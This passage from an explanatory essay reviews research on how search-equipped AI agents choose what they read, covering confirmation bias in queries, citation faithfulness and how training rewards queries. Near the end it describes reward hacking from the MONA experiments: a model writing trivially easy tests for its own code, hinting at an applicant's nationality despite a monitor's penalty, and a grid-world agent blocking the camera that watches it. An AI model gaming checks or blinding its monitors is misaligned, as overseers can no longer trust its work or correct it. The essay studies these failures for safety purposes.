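Suppose 40% of people received no bad news and have an 80% chance of succeeding at a task. The other 60% received bad news and have a 30% chance, but they forget the news two times out of three. So 80% of people remember no bad news, and half of them received none, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50%. These people estimate their chance of success at 55%, halfway between 30% and 80%. Half of them overestimate by 25 points and half underestimate by 25, so the average error is zero, as the equality requires. But if the task is worth attempting only with at least an even chance of success, 80% of people attempt it, while only 40% would with perfect memory.

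Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who don't fully allow for their habit. They multiply the term (1 − h)(1 − λ) by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is full allowance and 0 is complete naivety. At 0, everyone who remembers nothing bad thinks they have an 80% chance. The average estimate in the example rises to 70%, although the true average is 50%. They find complete naivety implausible in people, because someone who keeps forgetting bad news will probably notice the pattern. A model that starts each session with a fresh context can't notice a pattern across its own sessions, although it might learn of one from its training or instructions.

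Discounting also has a drawback, because people who know they forget bad news can't fully trust a clean record, even when it is genuine. The assistant would have the same problem if all ten of Harlow's deliveries had been on time. After a search that returned five of them, correct reasoning would give only 81%, whereas reading all ten would give odds of 1,024:1.

Several of the model's assumptions fit read-only memory:

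- Memories "can be lost but not manufactured", just as a model can leave a stored note unread but can't add one.
- A later self sees what the earlier self let through, as a later step in a session sees what earlier queries returned.
- The person may remember an action without remembering the reason for it. Bénabou and Tirole's example is someone who remembers drinking but not how much they wanted the wine, and so can't tell whether they were trying to forget something. A sub-agent that receives a query without the reasoning behind it is in a similar position.

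Other assumptions fit less well. In Bénabou and Tirole's memory game, the earlier self has already seen the bad news when it decides what to do about it, but a model usually writes its query before it has read the notes. Bénabou and Tirole say that choosing beforehand what to find out, as in selective search, has quite different implications. Their game better matches a model that has read the late records and then leaves them out of a summary, or one that sees a file name and decides not to open the file.

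The motive doesn't carry over directly either. It comes from a conflict between what a person wants now and what they will want later, and there is no obvious equivalent between two steps of the same model. In their analysis, a person without that conflict always gains from accurate information. They note that the same account of memory would also work with other motives, such as the pleasure of thinking well of oneself. For a model, the motive would have to come from somewhere else, such as training.

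Forgetting in their model also loses information, whereas an unread note stays in the store. Any later step with search access can still find the late deliveries if something in its context prompts a search.

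## What search agents look up, open and rely on in experiments

A model can in theory mislead itself by choosing what it reads. The closest experiments on how often running agents do this use document collections rather than memory stores.

A query affects an answer through the documents that the model finds, opens and relies on. The search surfaces a document if it appears in the results, and the model opens it by reading its full text. Reliance is how far the document then changes the model's answer or next action. Suppose the purchasing assistant wrongly recommends renewing Harlow's contract. It may never have searched for late deliveries, it may have seen the record in the results without opening it, or it may have read the record and recommended renewal anyway. A better search tool would help only in the first case.

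### Invented worlds with known answers

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded what the agents did at each stage. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Z.AI's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5. Each run used a "world" of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events. A program generated the documents, so the researchers knew which answer each one supported, and the models could not have learned the answers in training. Of the 1,000 worlds, 200 were used for each of three main experiments and 400 for variations on one of them.

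The model had one tool that searched by keyword and returned the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and another that opened a document in full. The search tool was deterministic and nothing the model did changed the documents, as with a read-only store. Each search or opening counted towards a limit of 3, 8 or 12 calls, depending on the experiment.

Xiao and Yu ran each model on the same world under different starting conditions and compared the results. A language model from a different family graded the answers as correct, incorrect or no choice, and another model settled doubtful cases. They counted an effect as detected only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero and it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

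### A suggested name turns up in the queries

One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents support the right answer, Dagny Vantiel, and three support a wrong one, Maren Corvane. In some runs, the user said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table compares runs with and without a wrong suggestion like this. "Opposing" documents are those that support the right answer.

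| Model | Runs that surfaced an opposing document | Runs that opened one | Gave the suggested name after opening one | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 12% of 41 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 0% of 66 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 6% of 51 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 45% of 135 | 21.5 |
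| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 25% of 146 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 18% of 148 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% of 150 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% of 156 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% of 154 | none detected |

(Xiao and Yu leave out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned no usable answer in 63 of 200 runs without the suggestion and 31 of 200 with it.)

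The two GPT models went wrong when they wrote their queries. The suggestion cut the share of runs that surfaced an opposing document by 55.5 percentage points for Luna and 41.0 for Sol. Luna's queries contained the suggested name 79% of the time, compared with 14% without the suggestion. The search tool matches keywords, so a query with "Corvane" in it tends to return documents that mention Corvane. Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether Luna was looking for support or only repeating a word from the question, but either way the query determined what Luna read next. When Luna opened an opposing document, it rarely gave the wrong name.

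Opus 5's queries leaned the same way, though less, with the suggested name appearing in 29% of them instead of 16%. Its searches still returned opposing documents as often as before, and its accuracy did not fall. With eight calls available, a few one-sided searches do little harm if another returns opposing documents.

### Earlier searches and the model's own guesses

The suggestions above came from the user, and a model may go along with a user out of trust or a tendency to agree. Self-influence concerns what the model itself has added to its context. In another version of the experiment, the model had to state its own hypothesis before searching. Changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and Xiao and Yu detected an effect only in GLM-5, whose accuracy rose.

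This is weak evidence that a model's own guesses are harmless, because the worlds are fictional. A model asked about an author it has never heard of has no reason to guess Maren Corvane, while the user's suggestion named her every time. An assistant with a real memory store could often base its first guess on its training or on notes it had already read.

The context also contains the model's earlier searches. To test their effect, Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten search steps that followed a false trail. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of documents about a delegation, its leader and her later career leads to the answer, but the inserted steps followed the organising committee. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if any later search returned mostly documents from the right chain. As a control, they inserted ten steps of about the same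 total length on neutral documents from the same world.

Eight of nine models changed strategy less often after the false trail than after the neutral steps. (Fable 5 was left out because its safety layer filters out fabricated tool histories.) Qwen3-Next changed strategy 100% of the time with no history, 87% after the neutral steps and 23.5% after the false trail. Compared with the neutral steps, the rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven other models and did not fall for MiniMax M2.5. The length of the history therefore can't explain the whole effect. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference.

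The models had not chosen those searches, though. Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the model did its own searching, but they rigged the first five result pages to favour the false trail. Many runs ended before the model reached an unrigged page. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 runs, but then changed strategy in 24 of them. Opus 5 reached one in 199 runs and then changed strategy in 85% of them.

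*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models test their own guesses in an adaptation of an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they obey the rule, and repeats this for up to 45 rounds. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "numbers that go up by two". If it tries 8, 10, 12, it learns that they obey the rule and keeps its guess. If it tries 1, 2, 3, it learns that they also obey the rule, which proves its guess wrong. An assistant that suspects Harlow of delivering late and searches only for late deliveries is running the same kind of test as 8, 10, 12.

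The researchers measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. Across 11 model configurations, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess. At 0.14, about one test in eight contradicted the guess. Configurations with higher ratios found the rule more often. In the six configurations that reason at length before answering, prompts to think in opposites, or to track two complementary rules at once, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

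Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that trying numbers that fit a guess isn't always a bias, because such a number can still get a no if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Their rules are mostly broad, so the useful tests are those that contradict the guess. Their models were testing a rule, not searching documents, but the guesses were the models' own, which makes this closer to self-influence than the suggested names are.

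In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) report much lower rates of confirmation bias for searches of the open web. They ran four agent frameworks, all using OpenAI's o3 model, on 300 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. A language model then read all the queries from each run, along with the right answer, and flagged confirmation bias if most of the queries were similar and focused on a single wrong candidate. It flagged 6.7% to 9.7% of runs, depending on the framework. In one example, the clues described someone who took a coordinator job in 2012, had a child born in the United States and released a debut single between 2010 and 2015. The answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses.

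The rate is low partly because the definition is strict. A run that spent a third of its queries on one wrong candidate would not count.

### How much the choice of query matters

In these harder tasks, models seem to draw their queries mostly from their own reasoning. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared, using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. For every model, more than half of the queries were based on something that had appeared in the model's reasoning but not yet in any retrieved document. Late in the runs, the share passed 60%. This isn't a fault in itself, since a researcher with a good idea would search for it too, but it means that what these agents read depends heavily on what they had already thought of.

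The choice of query also has a large effect on the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on the same 830 questions. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others were right 2.2% of the time. According to the paper, this means agents almost never answer correctly from what they already know.

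*LiveBrowseComp* gives a reason to doubt that. It measured the share of questions that each model got right in at least one of four attempts. With no tools, the average was 26.1%. With a search tool but no documents that supported the right answer, it fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 went from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models knew some answers that they failed to give after searching. Part of the drop could come from agents declining to answer without support, so it doesn't prove that the wrong documents persuaded them.

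### Opened, or left in the results

The wrong suggestion reduced the opposing evidence Qwen3-Next read mainly by making it less likely to open the documents its searches returned. The share of runs in which an opposing document appeared in the results fell by 9.5 points, while the share in which the model opened one fell by 32.5 points. When an opposing document did appear, the model opened one in 77% of runs without the suggestion and 39% with it.

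The results list can influence a model even if the model opens nothing, because a title or snippet may reveal a document's answer. Opening a document therefore shows that the model accessed the full text, but it may have already seen some of the evidence in the results list.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, placed the page containing the answer at the top of the agent's first search results, with its usual title and preview, so that finding it did not depend on the agent's query. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron on about 25 questions each. Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 38% to 46% of runs, and Qwen3.5 in 36% to 40%. In a separate test on 100 questions, they increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of answer-bearing documents retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points, but there was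 no detectable change in accuracy or in the share of runs that opened one of those documents.

Much of what the agents missed was listed in their search results. With direct delivery, the researchers placed the decisive passage in the context from the start. This raised accuracy by 34.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 18.0 points for Nemotron compared with placing the passage at the top of the results, although the interval for Nemotron reaches down to zero.

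### Read, and still wrong

MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the opposing documents, but often still gave the wrong answer. After opening at least one, it gave the user's wrong name in 45% of 135 runs, compared with 23% of 149 runs when the user had made no suggestion. For GLM-5 the figures were 25% and 1%. These percentages cover only the runs in which the model chose to open an opposing document, so they don't isolate a cause. They also depend on a rough test, which counts an answer if the judge marked it incorrect and the wrong name appeared in it.

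Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the system prompt, telling the model either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. They compared these runs with others that had the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction.

| Model | Seek evidence against: change in opening | Change in accuracy | Read both sides: change in opening | Change in accuracy |
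|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Changes are in points, and "opening" means opening at least one opposing document. Luna and Sol recovered much of their lost accuracy once they found the evidence. GLM-5 opened opposing documents about as often as before but became much more accurate, so the instruction must have changed something else, perhaps how the model weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often but became less accurate. An overseer who counted only openings would have missed GLM-5's improvement and mistaken MiniMax M2.5's decline for progress. Xiao and Yu tested only six models and call the experiments exploratory.

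Pagadala and colleagues studied how models rely on the passages they are given. They asked four models hard questions with no documents and kept each model's wrong answers. Then they asked again, supplying passages that contained the right answer. Some runs used the same passages but also included the model's wrong answer in the conversation, stated confidently as its earlier reply.

Nemotron's accuracy dropped by 16.1 points when its earlier answer was present. The other three models (Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss) lost at most 2.0. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss 12.6. In most of the cases that gpt-oss newly got wrong, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer instead of agreeing with the user.

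A model's own earlier statement can therefore affect how it uses evidence, though the effect was large in only one of the four. It had less effect on what the models read. When Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched for themselves with one of their wrong guesses in the conversation, they named the wrong candidate more often (10% instead of 2% for Qwen3.5, and 21% instead of 3% for Nemotron). But the first 50 pages they retrieved differed from those of a run without the guess only about as much as two such runs differed from each other.

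A model can fail to answer even when the evidence is in its context. In 19 of 51 runs where the decisive passage was there from the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and then returned nothing.

### Searching compared with having all the evidence

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu compare agents that search with models that receive every relevant document at once. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right candidate and two support the wrong one.

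In the search version, the first results page always contained one document for each candidate and one neutral document. The researchers swapped only the order of the two candidates' documents. The model could make three tool calls. In the full-evidence version, it had no tools, and the prompt included the text of all five documents, starting with one for either the wrong or the right candidate.

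Placing the wrong candidate's document first made searching agents more likely to give that candidate as the answer. Xiao and Yu detected this effect in nine of the ten models, with increases ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. For Fable 5, missing responses leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence in full, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

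It would be convenient to conclude that fixed retrieval, where a rule that takes no input from the model decides what to load, removes the order effect. The experiment doesn't establish that, for several reasons that Xiao and Yu give themselves:

- The searching model began with short snippets and had to spend scarce calls to read more. The other model had the full text of everything at no cost.
- In the full-evidence version, the researchers shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order, so more than the first position changed.
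- Few wrong answers did not always mean many right ones. With the wrong candidate's document first, GLM-5 declined to choose in 140 of 200 full-evidence runs.

A real fixed-retrieval system would also usually load only some of the relevant notes, whereas the full-evidence version left none out.

For Opus 5, the order of the list seems to matter because it affects which documents the model opens. With the wrong candidate's document first, Opus 5 opened a document for the right candidate in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs in which it had opened a document for the right candidate, so which documents it opens can't be the whole explanation for that model. The size of the effect also depends on the details of the tools, and for Opus 5 it ranged from 7.0 to 36.0 points across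 three versions of the interface.

### Why a log doesn't show reliance

A complete log of queries, results and opened documents shows what the model read but not what it used. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats the use of retrieved information, which it calls utilization or uptake, as separate from retrieval. An agent may overlook a retrieved record, misread its scope or apply an old strategy where it no longer works. Using a memory correctly can also mean rejecting it because more reliable evidence contradicts it.

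A simple way to tell whether a model used a document is to check whether the document's content appears in what the model writes next. *LiveBrowseComp* counted supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. The four models it tested used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. Yen and colleagues found that in 30.7% of runs by their framework, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the run but the agent did not use it. This kind of check can miss documents that influence a model without being mentioned, and it can count facts the model already knew. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) adds that similarity between a document and an answer is a poor measure of whether the document was used, because both are about the same question.

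#### Making documents disagree with training

Researchers can test whether a document affects a model's answer by using one that contradicts what the model learned in training and checking which answer the model gives. Results vary widely, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two such experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages supporting the opposing answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

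When a model's training and the document agree, the model may draw on either. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which source an answer came from. When either source alone was enough to answer the question, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the document.

Notes in a memory store often concern things that no model learned in training, such as Harlow's delivery in March. Such notes would conflict with little that a model already knows, so it may well rely on them more than the agents in these experiments relied on what they retrieved. None of the experiments tested this.

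#### Citations

Asking a model to cite its sources doesn't settle which documents it relied on. The model can produce an answer from its training and then attach a document that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for this by adding a statement from the model's own answer to a document other than the statement's source. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

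Those percentages lack a baseline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and also measured how often it cited the same document before any text was added to it. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still in its context.

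For relevant but uncited documents, the added words changed the citation in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three question sets drawn from Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth drawn from the web. For documents that the model had already cited elsewhere, the baseline was 100% because the researchers had picked them for having been cited, so a raw rate for those documents is almost useless for measuring post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and the agents' citations were no more faithful.

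#### Removing a document

A more direct measure removes the document and recalculates how likely the model would be to give the answer it gave. Write y for the answer, C for the context and C∖d for the context without document d:

```
reliance on d  =  log p(y | C) − log p(y | C∖d)
```

The answer stays fixed, so the model doesn't need to generate anything new and the calculation is cheap.

Scoring a document by the effect of removing it goes wrong when documents repeat one another. Suppose the assistant has two notes that both record Harlow's late delivery. It advises against renewal with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them, and 0.3 if it has neither. Removing one note changes nothing, so each scores zero, although removing both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3.

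ContextCite, which *SelfCite* (2025) describes step by step, deals with this by removing many random combinations of sources and fitting a linear formula that predicts the effect of any combination. Each source's weight in the formula is its score. For the two notes, the best linear fit to the probabilities across all four combinations gives each note a weight of 0.3, but it predicts an impossible probability of 1.05 when both notes are present. ContextCite avoids this by using log-odds, which have no upper limit.

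Researchers commonly check such scores by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that these checks don't test whether the model's answer is still correct.

#### Documents that lead to other documents

The selection channel poses a more basic problem. In the port-strike example, the model would not have written the query that led to Osei if it had not seen the note about Harlow's late delivery. But if a researcher deletes that note from the final context, the assistant's recommendation probably stands because the note about Osei is still there, so the late-delivery note would score close to zero.

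*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing an output in a conversation back to the earlier text that influenced it, then to whatever influenced that text. Applying ContextCite's scoring repeatedly in this way improved every measure used for every model tested, compared with applying it once. The method still scores a run that has already happened, and can't show what the agent would have searched for otherwise.

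To measure how a document affects the rest of a search, researchers have to change what the search returns partway through and let the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with an agent that searches Wikipedia up to four times per question. It concludes that how useful a document looks by itself does not predict its causal effect on a search with several steps. Estimating the effect of a single document takes many reruns, because an agent's searches vary from run to run even without an intervention.

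## How training can reward steering what is read

An agent's queries affect what it reads next whether or not its training rewarded that effect. If GPT-5.6 Luna was only repeating a word from the question when it searched for the suggested name, the effect on its context was a by-product. Training selects for the effect if some kinds of query earn more reward because of the text they bring back, and so become more common. Training then pushes the effect towards whatever raises the reward. A by-product can be just as one-sided, but nothing strengthens it. If the reward is for something other than accuracy, training could give a model the prosecutor's motive in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

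### How reinforcement learning trains a query

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update changes the model's parameters so that outputs from high-scoring attempts become more likely. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe search in these terms: queries are the actions, and the document collection is a hidden state that the agent sees only in part. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to search in this way. One training run goes as follows:

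1. The software gives the model a question and tells it that it can search as often as it wants.
2. The model reasons and searches in the loop described earlier. Each query returns the three best passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the run ends with an answer or at a limit on the number of actions.
3. A rule compares the answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Nothing scores the searches.
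4. The update changes the model's parameters, θ, roughly in this direction:

```
Δθ  ∝  Σₖ mₖ · Aₖ · ∇ log π(yₖ | all text before yₖ)
```

Here yₖ is the k-th token of the run. Aₖ, the advantage, is how much better the run went than expected. The mask mₖ is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a token that the search returned. (The algorithms in use also limit how far one update can move the model.)

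GRPO, one of the two algorithms Jin and colleagues tried, samples several runs for each question and compares them. Suppose five runs earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so in the usual version every token the model wrote in a successful run, including those in its queries, gets an advantage of about 1.1, and every such token in a failed run gets about −0.7. The algorithm never checks which passage a query returned, so queries of a certain kind become more common only because runs that contain them succeed more often.

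The retrieved passages are part of "all text before yₖ" for every later token, so they affect what the model writes and what reward it gets. The mask only leaves their tokens out of the sum. Without it, the update would also train the model to write out the passages itself whenever a run succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exactly right answers over seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it.

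The mask therefore doesn't stop training from changing which queries the model writes and what it does with the results, even though training can't change the passages. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, but it has the model restate the evidence it finds and trains on those restatements. A successful run then also reinforces the model's choice of what to carry forward from its reading. In Search-R1, the number of searches per run rose during training although the reward had no term for searching, presumably because runs with more searches found the answer more often.

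### Two kinds of incentive

Cause and effect in such a run form a chain:

```
query → context → answer → reward
```

The memory store and the earlier text also affect the context, and the reference answer affects the reward. The query does not affect the store, because the store is read-only.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams like this to work out what an optimal system would make use of and what it would try to influence. A variable has *value of information* for a decision if seeing it before deciding would raise the best achievable expected reward. The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the decision could change the reward by changing X. More exactly, let U be the reward, and let U with X set to X_d be the reward if X took the value that decision d would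 give it while everything else stayed as it was. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some d makes

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

A diagram allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore exclude side effects. For example, every query adds a line to the developer's log, but if the log doesn't affect the reward, there is no control incentive on it.

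The retrieved text has value of information for the answer, since an assistant that sees the delivery records can give better advice. The query produces that text, so the text can't have value of information for the query, which instead has a control incentive on it. The contents of the store do have value of information for the query, so it helps an agent to see a list of file names before it searches.

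(Everitt and colleagues analyse one decision at a time, so this treats the query as the decision and holds the model's later behaviour fixed. Their test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.)

### The same incentive under different rewards

A model looks things up only because it has a control incentive on its context, and this incentive is harmless if training rewards accuracy. In the example of the ten delivery records, its effect depends heavily on the reward. As before, Harlow has a 50% chance of being reliable, and the assistant recommends renewal if it thinks Harlow is at least 80% likely to be reliable. Its verdict is right if it recommends renewing with a reliable supplier or doesn't recommend renewing with an unreliable one.

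| What the assistant does | Recommends renewal | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten records | 43% | 86% |
| Searches for on-time deliveries and allows for having done so | 57% | 86% |
| Searches for on-time deliveries and treats the results as a random sample | 95% | 55% |

A reward for right verdicts would train the model out of the naive search. It would not favour either of the other two, because they differ only when exactly five deliveries were on time, and in those cases Harlow is as likely to be reliable as not. If the reward instead came from reviewers who like to see suppliers kept, the causal diagram would be the same, but training would favour the on-time search, most strongly in a model that ignores its own selection.

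Jin and colleagues scored answers against a reference, which is harmless. User ratings are less safe, because people may rate an answer they like above one that is true.

### Credit for each search

A model learns slowly from a single reward at the end of a run. If all five runs on a question fail, every run's advantage is zero, even if one found most of the evidence. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) also criticizes final-answer rewards for providing no supervision of individual retrieval steps. Researchers have responded by developing many ways to credit each search.

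Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compared several rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They built 14,000 training questions with known intermediate steps. One example asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, so the model has to identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. Their coverage score is the share of these steps for which the model has retrieved the evidence. A search earns credit only when it raises the score above its previous maximum, so repeating a search earns nothing. A run that finds the king and the dynasty but not the link between father and son scores 0.67. In a stricter version, the dynasty doesn't count until the model has found that link, so the same run scores 0.33.

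They then used the coverage score in training in two ways and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the reference answer. Training on the final answer alone gave 51.25. Adding the credit to the reward for the whole run gave 52.64, and adding it only to the tokens of the query that found the evidence gave 54.34. The researchers also used the seven question sets to make design choices, so these gains may be overstated. On separate questions, the model trained with query credit retrieved more of the supporting evidence, but its answers were about as good as the baseline model's when both had retrieved the same amount of evidence. Training seems mainly to have changed what the model read rather than how well it used what it read.

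Some methods work backwards from the answer. *STAMP* (2026) finds the cited documents that support the answer and credits the search or read that first surfaced each one. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) moves part of the reward for a stated fact back to the search that found it.

Other methods score a search by its effect on the model itself. *BiCAA* (2026) credits a search if its results raise the agent's own score for the correct answer. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the model's confidence in the correct answer after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading random ones. Both methods reward queries that change the model's later beliefs, so training selects directly for self-influence. The influence is towards the truth because the researchers know the correct answer. If a developer had no reference answer and used a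 reviewer's preferred answer instead, the same calculation would reward queries that make the model more confident in that answer.

Crediting each search also doesn't make training short-sighted. Huang and colleagues' query tokens keep their share of the final reward on top of their own credit, and *BiCAA* adds up the rewards of all the remaining steps. *PiCA* (2026) objects to methods that judge a step only by its local quality, and rewards steps according to the probability of success given everything that came before. In all three, a query can still earn reward through what the model searches for or concludes later. The incentives differ by scheme:

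| What earns a query its credit | Control incentive on the text it returns | Control incentive on later queries and contexts | Value of information in the store's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session's final reward, as in Search-R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The final reward plus a score for the query's own results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A score for the query's own results and nothing else | Yes | No | Yes |
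| Approval of the query, given without looking at its results | No | No | Only if the contents affect the approval |

### Approval without looking ahead by trial and error

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training with approval of this kind, which they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which a model learns a series of actions that scores well but that its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because the reward at the end also reinforces the early steps that set it up. Under MONA, the model is trained at each step to maximise only

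r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, r_I the immediate reward and r_A an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Later rewards don't flow back to earlier steps. The training still teaches the model to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful. Using Everitt and colleagues' definition, the researchers prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and its rewards.

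They tested MONA in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by bad code. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but better on independent ones.
- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but hinted at it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality in the application sharply reduced its score, but had no effect on the MONA model's score.
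- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent could block the camera that monitored it and then score twice. In the project's published data, as Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports, an ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did.

In the loan setting, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model may not have learned to hint at nationality as a way of evading the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, and the model still hinted instead of stating the nationality. They think it was probably already disinclined to mention it.

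This setting is the closest of the three to the selection channel, because one step determines the text that the next step reads. The loan model wrote that text, while a model with read-only memory could only pick it, but picking might be enough to influence the next step. For example, a purchasing assistant that is forbidden to tell a sub-agent that a supplier is foreign could pass on three true notes about customs delays. This is only an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved search.

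Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the environment returns something that the model can respond to, so each query would be a separate step. An overseer would read the context and judge whether the proposed query was sensible. "All Harlow deliveries" might get a higher score than "Harlow orders that arrived on time". The reward for the final recommendation would train only the recommendation.

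The overseer must not judge the query by what it retrieved. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score, the hints about nationality reappeared. Coverage scores and gains in confidence both depend on the retrieved text, so a developer who followed this rule could not use them and would have to give up the signal that produced Huang and colleagues' improvement.

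Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and they consider today's risks limited. Building a good approver is also hard. Heath replaced perfect approval in the camera setting with a trained classifier. His best version produced no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and he thinks the agents were undertrained.

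MONA also leaves an incentive to write queries that look good to the overseer. It removes only the pressure from training, so each query would still influence later ones as a by-product.

### Rewards that reach across sessions

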